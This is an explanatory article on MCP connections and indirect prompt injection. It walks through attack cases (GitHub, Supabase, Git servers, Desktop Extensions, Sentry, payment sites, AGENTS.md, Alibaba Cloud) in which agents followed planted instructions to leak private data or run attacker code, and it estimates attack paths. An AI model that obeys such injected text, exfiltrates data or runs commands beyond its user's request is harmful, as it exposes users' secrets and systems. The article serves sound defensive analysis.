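# Model Context Protocol connections and the damage an indirect prompt injection can do

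## What are MCP connections and indirect prompt injection?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets applications built on AI models read from and act on outside systems, such as a mailbox, a code repository or a company database. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following spring. It is often used in agents, programs in which a language model chooses an action, uses the result to choose the next one, and repeats this until it finishes a task.

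In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an AI agent will later read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as though its user had typed them. MCP matters to this attack because it gives the model both text written by strangers and tools it can use to carry out the planted instructions.

### The adapter problem

Before MCP, a developer who wanted an assistant to read a calendar wrote code for that assistant and that calendar. A second assistant needed its own code for the same calendar. Anthropic argued for the protocol in 2024 on the grounds that every new data source required its own custom implementation. Connecting M applications to N services could take M × N adapters. With a shared standard, each application and each service implements the protocol once, for a total of M + N implementations. For ten applications and fifty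 services, that is 60 instead of 500.

@IT's *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」*, an article from the Japanese trade press, does the same sum and calls it an idealisation. That seems right, since services differ and nobody wants every application to reach every service. MCP borrows its message flow from the Language Server Protocol, which earlier provided a shared standard for connecting code editors and programming languages. A shared standard reduces the number of adapters people have to write, but all 500 pairings remain possible, and each has become easy to set up.

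### Hosts, clients and servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation's *Architecture overview* defines three participants. The host is the application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code, that runs the AI model and holds its connections. An MCP client is the part of the host that manages the connection to one server. An MCP server is the program that offers an outside system's data and functions to the agent. If Visual Studio Code connects to a server for Sentry (a service that tracks software errors) and to another for the files on the user's disk, it runs two clients.

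Servers can offer tools, resources and prompts. A tool is a function that the model can choose to call, with a name, a text description and typed parameters. A resource is data that the application can read for context, such as a file or the layout of a database. A prompt is a reusable template for working with the model. For example, a database server might include a prompt with a few examples of good queries. Tools matter most here because they let a model change or send something.

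A connection is a server that the host makes available to an agent, together with the credentials the server uses, which people tend to forget. The same calendar server poses much less risk with a token that only allows reading events than with one that also allows deleting them and inviting guests.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an assistant to help prepare for tomorrow's meeting. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) uses this request to show how one question turns into calls to the calendar, recent Slack messages, related emails, and documents in Google Drive. The calendar call alone is enough to show the mechanism.

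The host's client for the calendar server can send a `tools/list` request before the user types anything. The server replies with a list of its tools, giving each tool's name, a human-readable title, a description of what it does and when to use it, and a schema that defines its parameters. The host merges the lists from all its servers into one registry and places the descriptions in the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. Some hosts now load most definitions only when the model needs them. Diario TI's *Los servidores MCP ya pueden entregar a Claude instrucciones de uso propias* reports Anthropic's claim that this can cut context use by more than 85% in setups with several servers. In either case, the server's author writes the descriptions, and the model uses them as guidance.

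The user's question goes into the same context. The model then outputs a proposed call, which is only text: the name of a tool and some arguments. The host intercepts it, may ask the user to approve it, and routes it to the right client. The client sends the server a message like this one:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "calendar_search",
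    "arguments": { "date": "2026-12-03" }
  }
}
```

The first line names the message format, JSON-RPC, which is a common convention for requests between programs. The `id` lets the client match the reply to the request. A real message also has a `_meta` field with the protocol version, the client's capabilities and normally the client's name. Google's *Scaling AI agent infrastructure with the MCP stateless updates* shows a fuller example that includes this field.

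Now the server queries the calendar service, and it does so with its own credentials. The maintainers admit in their roadmap, Model Context Protocol (2026), that existing servers lean on pasted API keys (fixed passwords for programs) and long-lived tokens. The calendar service checks the credential and answers. It has no means of telling whether the call began with the user's question or with a sentence that somebody else wrote. The reply travels back:

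```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "14:00 Budget review. Organiser: Dana Ortiz. Notes: please bring the Q3 figures."
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The host adds this text to the conversation, which takes one line in the documentation's sample code. The model can then answer the user or propose another call, such as a search of the mailbox for the Q3 figures, and the cycle repeats.

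Nothing has gone wrong in this example. But Dana Ortiz wrote the notes on that calendar entry, not the user or the company that runs the assistant. Anyone else who can send the user an invitation could have put text in the same place.

### Local and remote servers

A local server is a program that the host starts on the user's machine. It exchanges messages with the host over stdio, the standard input and output streams, and typically serves a single client. A remote server runs elsewhere, often at the company whose service it exposes, and takes requests from many clients over HTTP. In the Visual Studio Code example, the file server is local and Sentry's is remote. Remote servers can use ordinary web credentials, and the project recommends obtaining them through OAuth, the standard that lets a user give one application limited access to their account with another.

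"Local" describes only where the server program runs. A local server can still fetch web pages or open a mailbox hosted elsewhere, and this brings strangers' text into the model's context, just as it would with a remote server.

### Neighbouring standards

MCP builds on ordinary function calling, which OpenAI introduced in 2023. In function calling, a developer describes some functions to a model, the model outputs a name and arguments, and the developer's own code runs the function. MCP keeps that exchange and standardises where the descriptions come from and which program carries out the call, so that one company's server works in another company's host. Vendor connectors and plug-ins, like the early ChatGPT plug-ins, did a similar job for a single vendor's product. The terms now overlap, and the "connectors" in Claude's directory are MCP servers. The Agent2Agent protocol links an agent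 to other agents, whereas MCP links it to tools and data. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, cites research that found similar injection risks in Agent2Agent.

A company can also do without MCP. *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, an article on a French developer site, reports that the technology chief of the search company Perplexity said in March 2026 that the company was dropping MCP internally in favour of conventional web interfaces. Dropping MCP doesn't remove the injection problem, because an agent that reads a stranger's email through hand-written code is as exposed as one that reads it through an MCP server.

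### Versions

According to *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), David Soria Parra pitched the idea for the protocol to his colleague Justin Spahr-Summers in the summer of 2024. Anthropic published it on 25 November 2024. Each version of the specification is named by date. The first, 2024-11-05, suited a single desktop application connected to a program on the same machine. The March 2025 version added remote servers and authorization, and the June 2025 version added elicitation, which lets a server ask the user for a missing detail or a confirmation. A fourth version followed in November 2025. On 9 December 2025, the Model Context Protocol project announced its move to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block, so that no single vendor would own the standard.

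The fifth version, of 28 July 2026, changed the protocol the most. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026), based on the release candidate, shows the same tool call under the old and new rules. Under the old rules, the client opened with a handshake, and a server that kept sessions issued an identifier that the client repeated in every later request. This tied the client to the copy of the server that had issued the identifier, which was a nuisance for anyone running many copies. The new rules remove the handshake and the session. Every request carries what the server needs to process it, so any copy can answer. The release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes this stateless design as one of the changes developers had asked for most. The release also tightened authorization.

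A server that needs to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a half-filled shopping basket, now issues an explicit handle, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* lists this as the replacement for sessions. The maintainers prefer it because the handle is visible to the model, which can pass it from one tool to the next. Identifiers that used to stay in the transport layer are therefore now in the model's context, along with whatever else is there. The revision otherwise changes little for prompt injection, because it altered how messages travel between client and server but not how a tool's result is added to the conversation.

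No later version has been released as of late November 2026. The roadmap now targets 30 March 2027 for the next one, instead of December 2026. Optional extensions arrive faster. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced a public beta in which servers supply "skills", written instructions on how to use the service, alongside their tools. Diario TI points out that the announcement doesn't explain how anybody reviews those instructions.

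### Adoption

In the latest count, Soria Parra and Delimarsky report more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software development kits, the code libraries developers use to build clients and servers, in the 30 days to 23 November 2026. The figure for November 2025 was somewhat more than 90 million. The count uses data from public package registries and covers the kits for Python, TypeScript, C#, Rust and Ruby. The exact numbers are not reliable. On 28 July 2026, the project's release post put the monthly total at close to half a billion, while Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, said it had recently passed 400 million.

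Download counts don't measure how many people use MCP, or even how many developers do. An automated build that reinstalls its libraries twenty times a day can add twenty downloads a day, while a person can use MCP through a hosted assistant without downloading anything. Tool calls would be a better measure of use. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that tool calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 were 98 times their January level, after more than doubling within the month. It gives no absolute number, so the January level could have been low.

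Server counts are even less clear. Anthropic had over 950 servers in Claude's directory in July and claimed more than 10,000 connectors for Claude in November. Diario TI notes that nobody has independently verified the second figure, and the two may well measure different things. Some listed servers also don't work. Sohail tried to connect to 179 remote servers from two public registries and succeeded with 76, or 42%. Sohail deliberately chose a third of the sample from the larger registry from its more obscure entries, so users probably encounter a lower failure rate. The paper dates its measurement to June 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the official registry having opened in preview only that September.

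Even after a generous discount for all this, the growth over the past year is very large. More agents have more connections than a year ago, and many of those connections bring in text that strangers can write.

### Indirect prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the user types instructions meant to override the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker who takes no part in the conversation plants instructions in content that the agent later reads. This can be any content that someone other than the user or operator could have written, such as an email, a web page, a bug report in a public code repository, or the notes on a calendar invitation.

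Greshake and colleagues introduced this threat in 2023, before MCP existed. According to Sohail's summary, they showed that an adversary who controls what an application retrieves can subvert the model's behaviour without access to the user's input field. Sohail then treats the MCP version of the threat as tool poisoning, in which a malicious server's operator hides instructions in the tool descriptions. That is too narrow, because the threat also exists when the server is honest and its descriptions are accurate, as in the calendar example. If the notes on the invitation had contained an instruction addressed to the model, the server would have returned it as part of a correct answer to the query, and any call the model then proposed would have looked normal to the server.

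A language model has no separate channel for data, which is how conventional software largely solved a similar problem. If a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command, the visitor can write commands of their own. Developers prevent this by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as part of the command. A language model instead receives the developer's rules, the tool descriptions, the user's question and the tool results as one sequence of tokens (fragments of words), and it computes each new token from the whole sequence.

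Hosts insert markers to show where a user's message ends and a tool result begins, and developers train models to give the user's instructions more weight than instructions in a tool result. This helps, but the model processes the markers as input along with everything else, and no separate code enforces the preference it learned in training. A well-trained model may refuse planted instructions nearly every time, but training can't guarantee much more than that, and an attacker who can rephrase and try again may find a version the model follows.

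A second problem, which better labels wouldn't solve, is that users often want outside text to direct the agent. Someone who asks an assistant to fix the problem in a bug report wants it to follow the report's suggestions where they make sense, and someone else may explicitly ask it to do what an email requests. A model that ignored every instruction in retrieved text would be useless for such work. The model therefore has to judge which instructions fit what the user intended, and an attacker can write instructions that appear to fit.

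MCP doesn't supply the missing boundary. Its messages keep descriptions, arguments and results in separate fields, and the architecture page of the Model Context Protocol specification makes each client responsible for security boundaries between servers. But that separation ends when the host assembles the context, which puts text from the calendar server beside text from the mail server and the user's own words. The protocol doesn't cover how a host manages this. According to the documentation, MCP doesn't dictate how applications use their models or the context they receive. The specification has annotations for content's intended audience and priority, but neither identifies who wrote the text, and according to the roadmap most implementers haven't adopted them.

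## How does text planted in one system lead to an action in another?

MCP servers in the same host normally have no contact with each other, so a calendar server can't send a message to a mail server. The model connects them by reading the result of one call and then proposing the next, which the host routes to whichever server offers the tool. An attacker who can put text into the first result may therefore be able to choose the second call, and the second server will carry it out with the user's credentials.

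Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. The program has legitimate authority, and someone who lacks that authority tricks the program into using it for them. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password or break into a server. Most of the software involved can work as its developers intended, which makes it hard to say who should fix the problem.

### From a public issue to a private repository

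The clearest demonstration is Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). Researchers at the Zurich security company used GitHub's official MCP server to connect Claude Desktop to GitHub, where developers store and share code. Their test account owned a public repository with a small Pacman game and several private repositories with personal information. For the attack to work, the user only had to ask Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model, to look at the open issues on the Pacman repository. Issues are bug reports and requests, and any GitHub user can write one on a public repository.

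The researchers, playing the attacker, first opened a GitHub issue containing instructions for an AI agent. GitHub worked as designed, since public projects are meant to accept bug reports from strangers. It didn't check whether the text was safe for an agent to read, and it probably couldn't have done so reliably, because many honest issues also ask the reader to change or run something.

When the user asked about the open issues, the model proposed a call to list them. The server fetched the list, GitHub accepted the user's credential, and the host added the result to the model's context. These steps were also correct, but the host had no check to restrict the model's tools after adding a stranger's text to the context.

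Only the model failed to behave as its developer wanted. After reading the planted text, which Invariant calls an "About the Author" injection, the model looked for information about the repository's owner. No code outside the model checked its next proposed action against the user's request. The researchers describe their injections as fairly simple and say that many off-the-shelf detectors miss the attack.

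That proposal was to read private repositories. The GitHub server works on the user's own account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out, so the agent could reach private data through it. GitHub confirmed that the account had permission to read the files, but nothing checked whether a question about a Pacman game was a good reason to read them. A token limited to the public repository would have stopped the attack at this step.

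Finally, the model proposed a pull request, a suggested change to a project's files, on the Pacman repository. The server created it and GitHub published it, because the owner of a repository may propose changes to it. Anybody could now read the pull request, which contained the names of private repositories, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary. The private files and the draft pull request were in the same context, and the host had no rule to keep text from the files out of the pull request.

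This sequence is an attack path. Outside text leads an agent to read private data and pass it to an outward action, which is a tool call that sends data beyond the user's control or changes an outside system. One connection was enough in this case because GitHub's server let the agent read strangers' issues, read private files and publish.

### Approval prompts and a proposed rule

Claude Desktop asks the user by default to confirm each tool call, which could have stopped the attack. A user who read the confirmation prompts would have seen a request to open an unrelated private repository, then a request to publish their own salary. Invariant says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. This is plausible, but DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports it as the researchers' suspicion, and Invariant gives no figure. The demonstration is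 strong evidence about agents whose confirmation prompts nobody reads, but much weaker evidence about agents with an attentive user.

Attention helps less when the request looks right. The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) covers a July 2026 paper by researchers from Seoul National University, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Largosoft. They forged the details that accompany a message instead of hiding an instruction in it. A host typically gives the model a comment and its author's name as text, with quotation marks, brackets or line breaks between the fields. Ordinary software interprets these separators by strict rules, but a model infers the structure, and the researchers found that it could treat even a dollar sign as a quotation mark.

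They used this to write a GitHub comment with a forged author line that made it appear to come from the project's maintainer. When a developer asked a coding agent to apply the maintainer's fix, the agent proposed the attacker's command. The attack worked on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI if the developer approved the command. The developer had little reason to be suspicious of the approval request, because they had asked for the maintainer's fix and seemed to be getting it.

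Invariant argues that GitHub can't solve the Pacman problem with a patch to its server, because the server's code has no bug. Invariant instead proposes putting a separate program between the agent and the server to block any call to a second repository in the same session. In the demonstration, this would have blocked the first read of a private repository. It would also stop a developer from copying a fix from one project to another, so people will want exceptions.

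Invariant has a commercial interest in this advice because it offers both the product that would enforce the rule and a scanner it recommends for continuous monitoring. But the rule has an advantage over a detector because it works however the attacker words the issue. Invariant's post mentions no response from GitHub.

### A support ticket and a privileged database connection

An attacker can also use a database to get stolen data out, if they can read some part of it. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a demonstration of this by the security researchers General Analysis. Supabase provides databases for applications. In the scenario, a company's database has one table for customers' support messages and another for access tokens to other services. Row-level security, a set of database rules that determine which rows each user may see or change, prevents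 customers from accessing the tokens.

A developer asks Cursor, an AI code editor connected to a database through Supabase's MCP server, for the latest support tickets. One ticket, written by an attacker, contains instructions to read the table of tokens and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. The agent connects to the database as `service_role`, a privileged role that bypasses the database's row-level security rules. It reads the tokens and writes them into the ticket, and the attacker can see them by reopening it.

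The ticket form and the database both worked as designed. The form accepted a message from a customer, and the database ran queries from a role that could read everything. The database could not check whether the developer or the customer's message had prompted the second query.

Supabase's reply, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), objects that MCP doesn't bypass row-level security, but concedes that a server may run with higher privileges and that this one did. The objection is technically fair but makes little difference in practice, because the rules that restricted the customer didn't restrict the agent reading the customer's ticket.

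Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only mode, and Willison notes that this prevents the leak because the agent can no longer write the tokens into the ticket. Supabase calls prompt injection the main concern even in that mode. This caution is justified because the agent can still load the tokens into its context, and any other tool that sends data could then leak them.

Supabase also tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model not to follow commands in the results. It tested the warnings on weaker models, which are more susceptible, and experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. Supabase's final advice is never to connect an agent to production data (the live data of real customers) and to use a development copy or anonymised records instead. However, Supabase says many of its users build alone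 with AI tools and develop directly on the production database. These users are probably the least likely to follow the advice.

### Two servers that together run code

Anthropic's Git server, unlike the servers from GitHub and Supabase, had bugs. Git is a program that records the history of a project's files, and the server is a reference implementation that lets an agent use it. *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, published by the security company Cyata in January 2026, describes three flaws. An attacker could exploit them through anything the agent might read, such as a project's README file or a web page.

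An operator could start the server with a setting meant to limit it to one repository, but the server never checked the path in a tool call against that setting (CVE-2025-68145). A second flaw let the tool for creating repositories create them in any directory (CVE-2025-68143). The third was in the tools for comparing and switching versions, which passed one parameter straight to Git's command line (CVE-2025-68144). If the value looked like a command-line option, Git treated it as one, so an attacker could overwrite a file, usually leaving it empty.

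Cyata's claim that the flaws worked on any configuration holds for reading and deleting files, but running code required a second tool. Git has a setting that makes it run a command whenever it stages a file (marks it for the next saved version). The Git server had no tool for writing that setting. Anthropic's filesystem server could write it, because the setting is in an ordinary file, but had no tool for running commands. The researchers therefore used the Git server to create a repository, the filesystem server to write the setting, and the Git server again to stage a file, which made Git run the attacker's command. The file-writing function built into many code editors could replace the filesystem server.

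A user with this setup had approved a tool for version control and a tool for editing files. Neither approval looks like permission to run arbitrary programs, and someone reviewing either server alone could easily have missed that the two together could allow it.

Anthropic took nearly six months to fix the flaws. Cyata sent its first report on 24 June 2025, and Anthropic marked it "informative" the next day, leaving the flaw unfixed. On 6 July, the researchers reported that file deletion and code execution were also possible. Anthropic reopened the report later that month, accepted it in September and committed a fix on 17 December. For the parameter flaw, according to *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, the server now rejects values beginning with a hyphen and checks that the value refers to something Git recognises. INCIBE gives the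 repaired version as 2025.12.17, while Cyata and The Hacker News (2026) give 2025.12.18, so it is safer to require the later version.

These flaws have patches, but Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) reports a similar unpatched flaw in an old Anthropic reference server for Puppeteer, a tool that controls a web browser. Researchers at Glow Labs found that an injected instruction could make the server start any program instead of the browser. The user had approved browsing, and the host treated that approval as covering the injected call. The maintainers replied that they had archived the server in May 2025 and would not repair it. As of November 2026, nobody had seen an attacker exploit the flaw.

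### Calendar events and error reports that run commands

An attacker doesn't need a bug if one of the agent's tools already runs commands. Claude Desktop Extensions are MCP servers packaged so that a user can install them with one click. Unlike browser extensions, they run with the user's full privileges and without a sandbox, which would limit what they can access. In February 2026, LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* showed how an attacker could take over a computer through a Google Calendar event and one of these extensions.

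The researchers created a calendar event called "Task Management" with instructions to download some code and run its build file. They then asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". Claude read the event through the calendar connection and carried out both steps through an extension that can execute commands on the user's machine. The calendar returned the event accurately and the extension ran the commands it received, but there was no check on whether text from a calendar should be able to start a program.

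LayerX stresses that it used no hidden text or clever wording. The attack was easy, which makes the result more worrying, but the plain wording also makes the case less clear-cut than the GitHub one. The user had asked the agent to act on whatever was in the calendar. A reasonable assistant would take that as a request to sort out meetings, but it could also cover a task the user had put there as a reminder. The model guessed which was meant, and it had a tool that could do serious damage if the guess was wrong.

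Anthropic declined to change anything. It told Infosecurity Magazine (*New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*) that the problem was outside its threat model, the set of attacks it commits to defending against. The company said a target must have deliberately installed the tools and given them permission to run without prompts. LayerX calls the attack "zero-click" and says no confirmation appeared. Both accounts can be true if the user had already turned off confirmation.

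The company is right that the user chose this setup, but a user who lets an agent run commands has presumably agreed to commands that serve their own requests. They haven't agreed to run commands for everyone who can add an event to their calendar, and the permission setting gave them no way to allow only the first kind. LayerX's researcher assigned the maximum severity score of 10 himself. The 10,000 in the title is the number of active users of the extensions, and LayerX doesn't say how many of them had both a calendar connection and a command-running extension with confirmation off. LayerX reported no fix when it published.

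Attackers can plant text in data that doesn't look like a message, such as an error report. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack through Sentry, an error-tracking service that accepts reports from running applications. Tenet's researchers used public interfaces to submit a false error that contained what looked like repair instructions. A developer's agent later fetched unresolved errors through Sentry's MCP server and ran the attacker's code on the developer's machine. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* quotes Tenet's explanation that the agent can't tell whether a real crash or an attacker produced the report.

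Tenet counted 2,388 exposed organisations and saw more than 100 agents act on the false errors in controlled tests. According to the software vendor Pinggy, the organisations in the tests had consented, and 85% of the attempts succeeded. Most of the failed attempts were against agents that asked for confirmation before running an unfamiliar command. Sentry responded by filtering the specific text Tenet had used, but another attacker could avoid the filter by changing the wording. Sentry called the underlying weakness "not technically defensible" at the point where reports arrive, because genuine error messages also contain code.

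### Relays between agents, and a cloud service that wrote its own injection

An injection can pass through more than one agent before it reaches a useful tool. *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA* describes proof-of-concept tests by the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin. In these tests, one agent, such as a translation module with weak filters, passed an attacker's instruction to a second agent, which acted on it because it came from inside the organisation. This led to server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send network requests that the attacker couldn't send directly. Google, JP Morgan Chase, Weaviate, Rapid7, a French government digital agency and the US federal government acknowledged vulnerabilities.

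The best-documented case from the second half of 2026 involves Alibaba Cloud's command-line tool, because the recipient published what he received and the company then admitted sending it. The tool is not an MCP server, but the mechanism is the same in that an agent makes a call and the result contains instructions. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer's ordinary cloud queries began to fail after about an hour of use. Some returned 7,153 bytes of English text with instructions for the agent to send back information about the developer's machine and work, including his login name and email address, the location of his project's code, and the agent's own instructions and permitted tools.

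An agent on a developer's machine can often look up all of this with the developer's own access. The text also gave an address for the agent to send it to. The developer supplied nothing, and checked whether somebody had tampered with his connection. A separate program that verified the server's identity got the same response from Alibaba's own domain, but only when the request included the official tool's exact identifying string. These checks came from one machine, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the behaviour.

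Alibaba Cloud said on 2 December that the developer's rapid calls had triggered the response, which was a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse. It promised to stop sending countermeasures in the form of prompts. Its explanation doesn't fully fit the developer's finding that a single request could produce the response, though his account may have been flagged for his earlier heavy use. The company hasn't said whether any agent sent it data, and there is no evidence that one did.

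In this case the provider itself planted the text, through a genuine tool and a secure connection, whereas in the others an outsider did. A valid certificate can prove where a response came from, but that is no reason for an agent to follow instructions in the response.

### Demonstrations and confirmed harm

The GitHub, Supabase, Git and Desktop Extensions reports all describe demonstrations. A demonstration, such as a researcher taking data from a test account, shows that an attack path works. It takes further evidence to show that criminals use it, and still more to show that somebody lost data or money. Supabase wrote in its September 2025 reply that there had been no reported leak of a customer's data through MCP.

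Summaries of such work can easily suggest more than it showed. According to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Zero-Click RCE Vulnerability in Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes 10,000+ Users* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, the flaw lets attackers compromise the systems of more than 10,000 users, but LayerX described no attack on any of them.

However, real attackers have started to try indirect prompt injection. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools for it. In July 2026, the security company Zscaler found live websites with hidden instructions for AI agents. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes one that posed as the home of a Python library and told visiting agents to pay a small licence fee in cryptocurrency. Zscaler's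 research director suspected that the attackers had kept the fee low to stay within agents' spending limits. Zscaler tested 26 models in a sandboxed agent with browsing and payment tools, and 4 of them made the payment. The attackers' wallet had received some money, but no payment matched the requested amount, so there is no good reason to think a deceived agent sent any of it.

In October 2026, TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reported that Forever Security had found a hostile AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder. Coding agents read files of that name as standing instructions. This one contained instructions to install malicious software and steal session tokens, which can give access to accounts without a password. Forever Security says it stopped the attack before any meaningful damage. It reproduced the attack on Codex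 and Claude Code but couldn't establish how the file had reached the folder. The company believes the vendors have nothing to patch because the agents are meant to follow such files.

There is little public evidence of confirmed losses, but that is only weak evidence that losses are rare, because these attacks are hard to detect and trace. In an attack like the one on the Pacman repository, the logs would show a legitimate user's agent making calls that the user's account allowed. A company that later found that criminals had its tokens might never trace the theft to a support ticket.

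| Case | Entry point | Authority used | Result | Vendor's response and fix | Kind of evidence | Confirmed harm to a real victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, May 2025 | Issue on a public repository | User's GitHub account | Private data in a public pull request | Invariant Labs mentions no response; it proposes one repository per session | Demonstration | None reported |
| Supabase, 2025 | Customer's support ticket | Privileged database role | Secret tokens copied into the ticket | Read-only mode, warnings to the model, advice to avoid production data | Demonstration | None reported as of September 2025, according to Supabase |
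| Git and filesystem servers, January 2026 | README file, issue or web page | File access of both servers | Code execution, file deletion | Anthropic first set the report aside, then patched the server in December 2025 | Demonstration | None reported by Cyata |
| Desktop Extensions, February 2026 | Calendar event | User's full privileges on the computer | Code execution | Anthropic declined to fix it | Demonstration | None reported by LayerX |
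| Sentry, June 2026 | False error report | Coding agent's access to the developer's machine | Code execution | Filter for one specific text | Demonstration, including tests at consenting organisations | None reported |
| Payment websites, July 2026 | Hidden text on a web page | Agent's payment tool | 4 of 26 models paid in a sandbox | No vendor fix reported | Live attack sites, plus a laboratory test | Unproven; no payment matched the requested sum |
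| AGENTS.md file, October 2026 | File in the Downloads folder | Coding agent's access to the computer | Attempt to install malware and steal tokens | Nothing to patch, according to Forever Security | Live attack on a customer | No meaningful damage, according to Forever Security |
| Alibaba Cloud, December 2026 | Error response from the provider | Coding agent's access to the developer's machine | Request for local data; the developer sent none | The company promised to stop sending such prompts | Live request, admitted by the company | No evidence that any agent complied |

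## Why does an added connection increase the possible damage?

In the Pacman demonstration, the planted issue would have done little harm to an agent that could read only the one public repository. The damage came from the agent's tool reach, which is everything it can read, change or send through all its connections combined. A new connection usually extends that reach, but the danger it adds varies greatly and is sometimes almost none.

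It helps to separate how likely an attack is from how much it costs. A rough formula for the expected loss over a year is:

expected loss ≈ chance of meeting an injection × chance the agent obeys × chance nothing blocks the action × loss if the attack succeeds

A connection that supplies outside text, such as a web search, mainly raises the chance that the agent will read an injected instruction. Whether the agent follows it depends mostly on the model and partly on how well the instruction fits the task. Approval prompts, permissions and network controls can block the resulting action, but a connection that can send data out gives the attacker another way to extract it if one is blocked. A connection increases the damage a successful injection can do if it gives access to private data or can delete files, make payments or run commands.

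Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an agent has a 10% chance of meeting an injection this year and a 5% chance of obeying it, that the controls fail half the time, and that a successful attack costs $200,000. The expected loss is $500. If the company connects its payroll records and a successful attack now costs $1 million, the expected loss rises to $2,500, even though an attack is no more likely. If the company instead adds a source of outside text that doubles the chance of meeting an injection, the expected loss is $1,000. Because the factors multiply, doing both raises the expected loss to $5,000, whereas adding the two separate increases to the original $500 would give $3,000. The danger of a connection therefore depends on what the agent is already connected to.

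### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: the agent has access to private data, it reads content that an attacker could control, and it can communicate with the outside world. An agent that lacks any one of these can still do harm, but an outsider can't use it to steal data in this way.

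People most easily overlook a tool's ability to send data out, because the tool may not look like it sends anything. Willison points out that a tool can pass data to an attacker by requesting a web address, loading an image or giving the user a link to click. The address can contain the stolen text, which whoever runs the site can then read in their logs.

Willison had collected dozens of these attacks on commercial assistants since 2023. He says the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which attackers could send data out. A vendor can do that for a product whose tools it chose itself, but it can't do much for a user who combines one company's mail server with another company's browser. Willison criticizes MCP for encouraging people to mix tools like this.

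His advice is to avoid the combination. This would work, but it would rule out much of what people want agents to do. An assistant that reads, searches and answers mail has all three properties through a single connection. GitHub's server alone also provided all three in the Pacman case.

The protocol's maintainers have since adopted the idea. In a March 2026 post on tool annotations, Model Context Protocol (2026) argues that users routinely combine tools from several servers, so the risk depends on the whole session rather than on any single server. For example, how dangerous an email search tool is depends on what else the agent can do. The post also warns that if an agent has unrestricted shell access, and so can run any command on the machine, a single injected instruction could make it leak data. This is true whether the shell comes from an MCP server or the host, so a list of MCP connections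 can understate what an agent can do.

Combining servers can cause leaks even without an attacker. *MCPHunt* (2026) tested agents that used several MCP servers and recorded how often data crossed from one server to another in violation of a policy. This happened in 11.5% to 41.3% of cases, depending on which of five models the agent used. Instructions in the prompt reduced the rate to as little as 0.3%, though the effect varied between models. The rates suggest that an agent may move private data somewhere it shouldn't go while helping a user, which makes an attacker's job easier, although they don't measure injection itself.

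### Counting attack paths

An attack path for stealing data needs a connection that supplies outside text, one that gives access to private data, and one that allows outward actions. The same connection can fill more than one of these roles. If *u*, *s* and *x* are the numbers of connections that can fill each role, respectively, there are at most *u × s × x* paths.

For example, a company might connect an agent to a customer database and then add three more connections. The agent can only read the database, and only employees write its records.

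| Connections | *u* | *s* | *x* | Paths for stealing data (*u × s × x*) | Paths for harmful changes (*u × x*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer database | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plus web fetching | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plus mail | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Plus code repository | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 | 9 |

An agent connected only to a customer database can read private data, but it reads no text from outsiders and has no way to send data out. Adding web fetching creates one attack path, because web pages contain outside text and a requested address can carry data. Instructions on a page can direct the agent to look up a customer and put the record in the next address it requests. Adding mail raises the number of possible paths to eight, because there are now two possible sources for the malicious instructions, two for the private data, and two ways to send it out. A code repository can also serve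 all three roles, which brings the total to 27.

The number of paths a new connection adds depends on the existing connections. A connection that only gives access to private data adds *u × x* paths. Connecting the agent in the last row of the table to read-only payroll records would add 9 paths, for a total of 36. Another connection with all three properties would instead add 37, for a total of 64. A calculator adds none, because it only takes numbers from the model and returns a number.

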